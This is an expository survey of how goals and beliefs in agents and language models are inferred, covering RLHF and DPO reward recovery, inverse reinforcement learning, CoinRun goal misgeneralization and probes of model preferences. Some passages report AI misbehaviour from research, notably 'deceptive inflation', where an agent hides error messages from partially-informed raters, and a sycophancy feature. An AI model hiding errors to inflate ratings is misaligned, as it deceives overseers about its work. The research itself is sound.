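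Probabilities must also sum to 1, so a designer cannot raise one without lowering others. Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants punctuality to matter more and raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.8. If the extra 0.2 comes from late parcels, the preferences become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the robot treats late and broken parcels as equally bad. Shrinking the other two in proportion, to 0.15 and 0.05, avoids this. Similarly, if the designer splits the original "on time" outcome into "left at the door" and "left with a neighbour" and gives each 0.3, the robot treats either one as no better than a late parcel. A probability of 0 is worse, because any plan with the slightest chance of that outcome gets an infinite penalty. If every route might break a parcel, the robot can't rank them. Designers can avoid most of these mistakes by choosing utilities first and then converting them to probabilities.

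The notation can even remove the distinction between an agent's goal and its expectations. Some older papers on active inference write P(*o*) both for the observations an agent's model predicts and for the observations the agent prefers. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* shows that a modeller who takes this literally can end up with an agent that prefers exactly what it expects. If both distributions assign the same probability to each observation given a state, and to each state given an observation, then by Bayes' theorem they must also assign the same prior probability to every state. More recent papers avoid this mistake, but agents that learn their preferences by counting what they observe can still come to prefer roughly what they expect, like the ones that came to prefer the hole they had fallen into.

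### Soft, hard and step-by-step goals

Torresan and colleagues tested how the choice of preference probabilities affects agents on their grid of nine squares. A "hard" preference puts nearly all the probability on one target square, while a "soft" one also gives some to other squares, with more for those nearer the target. They tested each type with a separate target for every step, which they call goal shaping, and with the far corner as the target throughout. They ran ten agents for each of the four combinations, for 200 episodes of five steps. Each agent chose among 256 plans, six of which led to the corner.

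Agents with hard, step-by-step targets did best. Those with soft, step-by-step targets took longer to learn and still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without step-by-step targets, the success rate improved, fell sharply at around episode 50 and quickly recovered, and at least 60% of agents succeeded in most later episodes. Among these agents, those with soft preferences did slightly better, spending 15% of their time on the target square compared with 14.2% for those with hard preferences. An agent that always took a shortest route would have spent 20% of its time there.

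Part of the explanation is that agents without step-by-step targets gave good scores to plans they had hardly tried. Suppose the preferences are 0.92 for the corner and 0.01 for each other square. A familiar route to the corner spends three steps on squares the agent knows are not the corner, and each adds −ln 0.01, or 4.61, to the plan's divergence from the preferences. For an untried plan, the agent may think all nine squares equally likely at every step. That flat forecast adds only 1.91 per step, because it diverges less from sharply peaked preferences than a forecast peaked on the wrong square does.

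| Plan | Total risk over four steps | Total average code length |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route to the corner | 13.90 | 13.90 |
| Untried plan, result unknown | 7.62 | 16.41 |

The agent minimises risk, so it favours the untried plan. If it minimised average code length, or equivalently maximised expected utility, it would take the familiar route. Both columns use the same preferences, so the mistake comes from the rule for scoring plans. With step-by-step targets, the familiar route matches its target at each step and its total risk is only 0.33.

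Torresan and colleagues see some benefit in this, since it leads agents to try neglected plans and learn what they do. The agents also recovered from many of the bad scores because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, so a single overrated plan didn't always determine the action. But the designers had asked for an agent that reached the corner, and they had not chosen how far to compromise that goal for exploration.

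### Language models as a forecast multiplied by a reward

A language model starts out as a forecaster. Developers first train it to predict text, so the probability it gives to a sentence estimates how likely it is that somebody would write it. They then usually train it to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers in a way that fits their choices. The developers adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a saved copy of itself, called the reference model. They maximise

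average reward − β × KL[policy ‖ reference]

where β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that does this best is

policy(*y*) = reference(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z

for each answer *y* with reward *r*(*y*). As before, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5. A keeps its weight of 0.9, and B gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each weight by their total, Z ≈ 1.639, gives a policy of 0.549 for A and 0.451 for B. This policy scores 0.247 on the quantity the developers maximise. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.1, and always giving B would score −0.15, because the penalty would exceed the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) briefly proves that no policy can do better than the one in the formula. The quantity equals β ln Z minus β times a policy's divergence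 from that one, and the divergence is smallest, at 0, when the two are the same.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. This explains why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and story-writing in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. They argue that even a perfect reward would have this effect, and suggest that frameworks such as active inference, which aim at a whole distribution, may suit language models better than reinforcement learning.

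The Bayesian reading is mathematically correct, but the reward isn't evidence about what people write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Before preference training, a probability of 0.5 for the misconception might be an accurate forecast. Afterwards it might be 0.05, although no fewer people hold the misconception. The distribution is now a policy rather than a forecast, and it combines the original forecast with the reward.

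The formula also describes only the end point of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches the Bayesian answer as it converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early.

Someone who sees only the trained policy can't tell which part of it came from the forecast and which from the reward. With β at 0.5, all three of these cases produce the same policy:

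| Reference (A, B) | Rewards (A, B) | Policy (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0.549, 0.451 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.099, 0 | 0.549, 0.451 |
| 0.549, 0.451 | 0, 0 | 0.549, 0.451 |

The developers wanted B in the first case and A in the second, and had no preference in the third. The same freedom let the two farmers agree about every crop. But developers usually still have the reference model. Dividing the policy by it gives 0.610 for A and 4.51 for B. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 2, and multiplying that difference by β recovers the reward difference of 1.

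### Rewards recovered from a policy

Rafailov and colleagues used this calculation to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, begins by solving the formula for the reward:

*r*(*y*) = β ln[policy(*y*) / reference(*y*)] + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so calculating it for a real language model takes too much computation. But it is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The standard model of raters' choices, the Bradley-Terry model, uses only that difference. It gives the probability that a rater prefers B to A as 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so if B's reward is higher by 1, raters choose B 73% of the time. Developers can therefore adjust the policy directly until the reward differences it implies fit the raters' choices. If raters choose B 73% of the time,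 the method should move the model's probabilities for A and B from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.549 and 0.451, without anybody writing down a reward.

The rewards are fixed only up to a constant for each question, so rewards of 0 and 1 for two answers to the same question are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 6. This is harmless when the model is choosing between those answers, but nobody can use the recovered rewards to compare answers to different questions. The goal is also no longer stored separately, since it exists only as the difference between two networks.

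That difference can poorly reflect what the raters wanted. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. They compared rewards recovered from the policy with those of an ordinary reward model, which scores the network's internal representation of an answer. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the recovered rewards ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

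Random guessing would have been right half the time, so training must have pushed the reworded answers in the wrong direction. Razin and his co-authors trace this to how the model assigns probabilities to words. Raising the probability of one word at a given position in an answer lowers the probability of the alternatives, including synonyms. A designer who raises the probability of one outcome in a preference distribution likewise lowers that of the others, but here the shift happens unseen during training. The recovered rewards did as well as ordinary ones, or better, when the subject of the questions changed instead of the wording.

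A policy can also contain a goal that it never acts on. Razin and colleagues trained models to tell whether a route through a network of points visits each point once and returns to its start. The rewards recovered from these models identified the correct routes in 99.3% of test cases, but the models never produced a correct route. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to ten in a billion, its reward rises by 2.3 times β, but the model still almost never gives it.

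The formula returns a "reward" for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used it to compare two families of models, Llama and Gemma. They asked the models to name the greatest thing ever in one word, then calculated the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. "Freedom" had the highest reward, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings they tried. The raw ratios misleadingly gave extreme rewards to junk words that neither model would say, so the researchers weighted each word by how likely the models were to use it.

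They treat this reward as a difference in values, which is reasonable for a question about the greatest thing ever. For other questions, it may be a difference in beliefs. If only the newer of two models was trained on last month's news, it will give a higher probability to the name of a minister who has just taken office, and the formula would count that difference as a reward for saying the name. If anything besides rewards changed between the two models, a ratio of 4.51 for answer B doesn't show that the developers rewarded B.

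Using a separate reward model doesn't keep beliefs and goals apart either. Developers usually build reward models from language models, and Christian and colleagues found that some of the language model's tendencies remain. One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same comparisons. For the same question, the first scored variants of "Love" highest and the second scored variants of "Freedom" highest. In the researchers' own training runs, the difference between the two families shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With Qwen models, a third family, a gap remained even after that many. So what a network learned from predicting text affects what it later scores as good, even when the raters' choices are the same.

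### What the raters believed

Raters' choices depend on what they believe as well as on what they want. Suppose 70% of raters hold a certain misconception, and all raters pick the answer they think is true. The misconception wins 70% of the comparisons, so under the Bradley-Terry model its reward exceeds the true answer's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and β is 0.5, the trained model will state the misconception 84% of the time. All the raters wanted the truth, but the reward model learned to score a falsehood above it. It would have learned the same scores if all the raters had known the truth and 70% had preferred to hear the falsehood.

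This makes a belief work like a goal. A rater who learns the facts will choose differently next time, but the reward model doesn't change unless somebody collects new comparisons and retrains it. The language model may even have learned from its training text that the claim is false, but this doesn't change the reward for stating it.

Raters may also lack information that the system has. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies raters who see only part of what an agent does and must guess the rest. It explicitly models their beliefs and proves that training on their choices can produce "deceptive inflation", in which the agent makes its work look better than it is. For instance, a programming agent could earn higher ratings by hiding its error messages than by fixing the errors. It would be doing to its raters what the agent with the lamp did to its thermometer. Developers who knew what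 the raters believed could correct for this, but they can't learn those beliefs from the comparisons alone.

Disagreement between raters is just as hard to interpret. Korbak and colleagues report that in two well-known projects, raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be about taste and some about facts. A developer might want to respect differences in taste and correct factual errors, but a reward model combines both into a single number.

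To test whether writing a planning agent's goals as probabilities has changed anything important, a designer can convert the preferences back into utilities and rank some plans by expected utility. If the agent ranks them the same way, the probabilities are only notation. The delivery robot with its first set of preferences fails this test, as does an agent on the grid that prefers an untried plan to a familiar route. The test won't detect preferences placed on the wrong thing, such as a thermometer reading, but an ordinary reward function wouldn't prevent that mistake either. The framework causes serious problems when the same evidence updates both preferences and forecasts, because there is then no fixed goal to convert back.

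Trained language models are harder to check because their developers never wrote the goal down separately. The developers can recover what training rewarded if they have kept the reference model and know β. To find out whether training rewarded what the raters wanted, they also need to know what the raters believed.

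## Telling an unusual goal from a false belief by behaviour

An observer who sees only what an agent does has to guess both its goals and its beliefs, and the agent may also reason badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites here, but each leads to the same bet because it is paired with a different belief.

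Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, looks for a reward that would explain what an agent was recorded doing. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. A program proposes a reward, works out how an agent pursuing it would act, compares this with the record and adjusts the proposal. The method usually assumes that the agent knows how the world works and chooses well apart from random slips. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this research alongside parallel work in economics. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

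Behaviour can fail to reveal an agent's reward even when the agent makes no mistakes and has accurate beliefs. Suppose a robot in a hall can turn left to a storeroom, which leads only to a charger, or right to an empty office. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. One robot gets a reward of 10 for going from the storeroom to the charger. Another gets 9 for turning left in the hall and nothing afterwards. Turning left is worth 9 to both, so they behave identically. If an engineer swapped the two corridors and told the robots, the first would turn right to reach the storeroom, while the second would still turn left.

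Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two environments that work differently enough determines its rewards up to a constant. This holds only if the agent knows how each environment works. A robot that wanted the charger but hadn't noticed the swap would also turn left.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent reasons well. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. Their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching cannot help. Even so, for any reward whatever, some planner would turn it into the observed policy. These are some of the pairs that fit Alice, if she does in fact play well for money:

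| How Alice chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She plays well | Money |
| She plays as badly as she can | To lose money |
| She takes whatever action pays most at that moment | To do exactly what she does |
| She takes whatever action pays least at that moment | To do anything except what she does |
| She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Nothing |

All five pairs make the same predictions about Alice, so any of them would work for predicting her, but the choice matters to someone who wants to help her. An assistant that accepted the first row would advise her on how to win, one that accepted the second would help her lose, and one that accepted the last would see no reason to do anything. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible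 loss.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy takes a million bits, and an instruction such as "run this planner on this reward" takes 100. Adding that instruction to any planner and reward that fit her behaviour gives a program for her policy, so every such pair takes at least 999,900 bits. The last row, in which she wants nothing, needs only her policy and an instruction to follow it whatever the reward, which takes about 1,000,100 bits. That is within about 200 bits of the simplest explanation possible. The second row is only two minus signs longer than the first, one for the planner and one for the reward.

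The argument about minus signs is hard to rebut because it applies however simple or complicated people are. But it depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code to write. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem.

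They also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the empty ones. An account of human biases would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about what counts as rational. The argument is plausible but not decisive. If Alice's brain contains a planner and a reward, the shortest program for her policy may consist of those two parts, and the true explanation would then be about as simple as the empty ones. Simplicity alone would still not identify it, but adding a modest assumption might be enough.

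The argument also treats Alice only as a policy. If she were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she bases her bets on the strength of her cards or on Bob's behaviour.

Without looking inside Alice, an observer could show her Bob's cards. If she sees that he has the winning pair and matches his bet anyway, she presumably wants him to win. But the test works only if she reasons well. If she wanted money but played as badly as she could, she would make the same bet. The observer has to rule out that possibility on other grounds, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

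### Inferring mistakes and preferences together

Evans and colleagues built assumptions of this kind into their program for explaining the walk to the doughnut shop. It allows for walkers who have false beliefs, choose partly at random or give in to temptation, but not for walkers who try to do badly. To represent temptation, it divides an outcome's utility by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. With a *k* of 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the agent prefers $100 today. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the amounts count as 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, though, it would prefer the $100. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

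If the walker who stopped for doughnuts gave in to temptation, he was naive. In another episode, the walker takes a longer route to the vegetarian café, as a sophisticated agent would to avoid passing the doughnuts. But he may have been heading for a noodle shop that he didn't know was closed. The program's conclusions about beliefs and preferences therefore depend on each other. The detour suggests that he likes noodles if he expected the noodle shop to be open, but gives no information about noodles if he knew it was closed.

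Human judges also relied on what they knew about the walker's beliefs. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips to the vegetarian café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other groups, who didn't have this background, had favoured explanations based on false beliefs and preferences.

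In a third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts on two trips and the vegetarian café on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so too. A version of the program that did not account for temptation concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts, because the walker chose them more often.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% was seven points, so people may have been evenly split. The walkers were also invented, so they had no real preferences to check the answers against. The experiments show that the program explains behaviour much as people do, but not that either explanation is correct. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a standard other than human judgement.

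Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, review work showing that when an agent can vary its actions continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of its behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They therefore collect behaviour from tasks whose rewards they already know and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour, without assuming a model of how the agent errs. On simulated tasks with a robot arm, the network inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

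The known rewards replace normative assumptions, but they help only if the new behaviour comes from the same kind of agent as the behaviour in the training data. If everyone in the training data who matched a bet wanted money, the network will predict that Alice does too. An agent with a truly unusual goal is the hardest case for this method, as for any method that relies on what most agents are like.

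### The agent that ran past the coin

A well-known machine learning experiment raises the same question as Alice's bet. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In later levels with the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. This older experiment used a small network and an arcade game, so it is no guide to what current systems can do.

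The agent still got the coin quite often, because coins tend to lie in the path of anything that runs through the level. *CoinRun* (2023) later repeated the experiment, and an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

We could describe the agent as wanting to reach the end of the level, or as wanting the coin and falsely believing that it was at the end. The agent ran past coins in plain view, which counts against the second description unless it couldn't recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

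| Description | Runs past a visible coin | Goes through the wall and keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin, thinks it is at the end | Only if it doesn't recognise the coin | Only if it thinks the coin is further on |
| Wants to reach the end wall | Yes | No |
| Moves right | Yes | Yes |

The last description fits best, but it doesn't fit the whole network. The part that chose actions kept going right, while the part that estimated the value of each situation gave its highest values just before the wall. Neither part treated the coin as important. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the value estimates were about the same with a coin as without one.

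It is doubtful whether the agent had a false belief. It saw one image at a time, had no memory of earlier images and did not learn during the tests. If it reached the end and found no coin there, it could not record this, so it could not have changed any belief about the coin during a game.

Further training could change the agent's behaviour, but this wouldn't show whether the behaviour came from an unusual goal or a false belief. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent go for them anywhere. Such training would change the behaviour in either case, by correcting a false belief about where coins are or by replacing a goal of moving right.

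The case for calling "move right" a goal is that the agent pursued it competently, getting past obstacles in levels it had never seen. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for goals that compares how likely a path would be for an agent pursuing some goal with how likely it would be for a "device" that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. They tried the test on scripted paths through a grid, and when a path led to where the target used to be, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the path. But the agents in the comparison differed only in their goals. An agent that wanted the target but was wrong about its location would have taken the same path, so the test can't distinguish an unusual goal from a false belief. The computation also quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

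An agent with a memory would allow a better test. If it wanted the coin and found nothing at the end of the level, it should go back and look. *CoinRun* describes a second agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there, and it went back for the coin where the ordinary agent stayed stuck. An agent that understood language would allow an even simpler test, because someone could tell it where the coin was. If it believed them and ran to the end anyway, a false belief about the coin's location could not explain its behaviour.

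### Fixing one half from outside

Rawat and Rust explain why behaviour alone is not enough to separate goals from beliefs by counting unknowns. In a world with ten situations and two actions, a policy consists of ten numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each situation. By their count, it takes 211 numbers to describe the rewards, beliefs and patience behind it. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people know the true probabilities. This assumption, which they call "rational expectations", rules out false beliefs. If a traveller avoids a bridge because he wrongly thinks it is closed, an economist using this method will conclude that he dislikes the bridge.

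An observer who knows what people want can also hold that goal fixed and infer their beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After limiting the form the servers' beliefs could take, they used the servers' choices to infer how the servers thought each kind of serve would affect their chances of winning.

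An observer who knows either an agent's goals or its beliefs can infer the other from its choices. For example, if a person can bet on heads or tails for the same prize, their choice shows which they think is more likely, because only the probabilities can explain it. Richens and colleagues use this to recover a world model from an agent that accepts goals as instructions. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door work 70% of the time. An observer asks it to try ten times and aim for either at most *k* successes or more than *k*, using its first action to show which it has chosen. When *k* is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so the robot should aim for that. When *k* is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so it should switch. The observer sees the switch at 7 out of 10 and estimates the probability that an attempt works at 0.7.

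A robot that wrongly thought its attempts worked half the time would switch at 5. Comparing its answers with the door's actual record would reveal the false belief. The main theorem applies only to agents that succeed nearly as often as possible in the real world, so it does not cover this robot. But Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure works if the agent instead chooses nearly as well as possible by its own world model. The procedure then recovers what the agent believes, true or false. For this, the observer must assume that the agent has a world model and acts on it fairly consistently.

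The method can work even when agents are not fully competent. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. For agents that act partly at random, Cifuentes requires only that they always succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The observer then looks at which option the agent favours.

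None of this would have worked on the CoinRun agent. It took no instructions, so nobody could give it a known goal and watch what it did, and its own goal was in question.

### What an agent would like to know

Observers can also learn about an agent's goals from which information it prefers. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, shows that if an observer knows someone's prior, a finite number of her comparisons between sources of information reveals the probabilities at which she would switch from one action to another. A few facts about how much more she values one source than another then determine her utilities, except for any amount she receives regardless of her action.

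If the observer doesn't know the woman's prior, the ambiguity between her beliefs and her goals returns. The woman who doubted that the café was open gave that a probability of 0.1, and valued a coffee at 10 and a locked door at −2. Suppose another woman thinks the probability is 0.5, and values a coffee at 2 and a locked door at −3.6. Each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility is the same for both women, 1 for the coffee and −1.8 for the locked door. Both will therefore try the door if they see anything at least 1.8 times as likely when the café is open as when it is closed, and a look at the café's lights is worth 0.54 to each of them. Whitmeyer proves in general that an observer can work out the value of every source of information to someone without learning her prior.

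A small reward of known value would tell the two women apart. If someone offered each woman a euro for correctly guessing whether the café was open, the first would say it was closed, while the second would have no reason to prefer either answer. This assumes that a euro is worth as much to them when the café is open as when it is closed. Telling them that the café is open would not tell them apart, because both would go in.

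Sometimes the observer doesn't need to tell the possibilities apart. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that a quantity can be certain even when the reward is not, if every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same value for it. For example, if an engineer added a reward of 12 for turning right in the hall, the robot that wants the charger and the robot that likes turning left would both turn right, because turning left is worth 9 to each of them. The engineer can predict this without knowing which robot she has, but she can't predict what it will do if she swaps the corridors.

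## Reading off and auditing goals in learned models

An engineer who can examine the inside of the robot in the hall has more evidence than one who can only watch it turn left. To show that it wants to reach the charger, she would have to find an internal state that meets three conditions: she can decode it from the robot's internal activity, altering it changes where the robot goes, and it stays the same when the robot learns a new fact, such as that someone has swapped the corridors. A stored plan to turn left could meet the first two conditions but not the third, because learning of the swap should change the plan. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, also decoded the sequence of moves that their grid-walking model was planning. That sequence depends both on where the model thinks the goal square is and on its trying to get there, so decoding the plan does not by itself separate the two.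 Like the updating test, the third condition applies only to what an agent wants for its own sake.

David Lewis posed a general version of the engineer's problem in 1974. As Chalmers recounts, Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but the developers of a neural network can record nearly everything that happens inside it. They still have no agreed way to infer beliefs and goals from those records.

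### Concepts and attitudes

Chalmers calls the search for such a method "propositional interpretability". A proposition is what a sentence states, and a system can believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. Finding the concepts active in a system doesn't show which propositions it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition still doesn't show whether the system believes, wants or supposes it. In Chalmers's example, a system may believe that a war has begun or may have war as its goal.

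Many current tools find only concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that redescribes another network's activity as a short list of active units from a very large set. Researchers who applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model, found a unit that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they amplified the unit, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But the unit's presence is no reason to think that the model had wanted to talk about the bridge before they intervened. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so this unit may mark a trait rather than a goal of flattering anyone.

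Philosophical theories of what mental states represent mostly rely on two principles, information and use. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. For example, some cells in the visual system represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. Under the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to do something about. Goals depend mainly on use, and they are usually defined in terms of beliefs. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. An auditor who alters a state and observes the effects therefore still needs to know what the system believes to identify its goals.

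Chalmers proposes, as a long-term aim, a "thought log" that records an AI system's goals and judgements. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Nobody has built a general system that does this. Many language models write out reasoning before answering, and this sometimes includes goals, but it is not a reliable thought log because it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer and leaves things out.

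### Utilities fitted to choices

One way to look for a language model's goals is to offer it many choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a letter. They then gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities and adjusted the curves to fit the answers. If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, each with a variance of 0.18, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

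The fit was better for larger models. The largest had cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model, released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

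A good fit is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), its selection rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice. The network scores each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula that Wentworth applied to utilities. Anyone can therefore call the scores utilities, whatever produced them. It is more useful to test whether the scores depend on the content of the options. The models in that research were coherent about economic content, but their choices also depended on irrelevant features such as an option's position in the list.

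In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the wording or format of a question can determine whether a model shows a preference at all. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. In a separate test of five models on opinion surveys, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words often moved the answers further than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries.

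The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o was indifferent. People also tick the middle box to avoid saying something awkward, and a neutral option can hide a slight preference, just as a forced choice can exaggerate one. But it is hard to maintain that a model would sacrifice ten people for one when it declines to rank them once a neutral answer is allowed.

Even a stable choice may reflect the model's beliefs about what an option involves. Suppose a model values every life saved at 1 and a new famine at −100. One option reports that ten people have been saved from starving in a country where the model already knows of a famine, and the other reports the same for Switzerland. The first is worth 10. The second implies that Switzerland has a famine, so it is worth −90. Utilities fitted to the model's choices would show a gap of 100 between the two groups, although the model values their lives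 equally. Mazeika and colleagues encourage this reading of the options by asking about the state of the world that each one implies. The model would then be ranking pieces of news, as the agent does in Jeffrey's theory. An experimenter could make the question clearer by stating in each option what happens to the other group.

Some of Mazeika and colleagues' results show that some fitted utilities measure what the model expects an event to lead to, and so would change with its beliefs. In larger models, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average of the utilities for particular candidates, weighted by how likely each was. The researchers also described situations that could lead to good or bad outcomes with given probabilities. Larger models ranked the starting situations much as a value function would, but not when the probabilities were unrealistic.

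The preferences inferred from a model's choices may also fail to motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt also included a direct appeal to work hard, the resulting entries won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to do better.

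Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that carry over to other settings. The models' beliefs could also explain the result. A model that doubts whether the sponsor exists, or whether extra effort would help it win, has no reason to work harder for a prize it wants. Another of their experiments is partial evidence against this explanation. When winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse work, and judges preferred it to work done with no prize only 40.5% of the time. The models evidently responded to the prize. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, so the models may have reacted to the harmful words without believing the sponsor existed.

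### Probes for truth and probes for preference

Researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe, and they can get them for beliefs about a simple world. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read from its activity which piece was on each square, and could check every reading against the actual board. When they altered the activity so that a black piece registered as white, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece on that square. The activity therefore carried the right information and the network used it, which makes a good case that it was a belief about the board.

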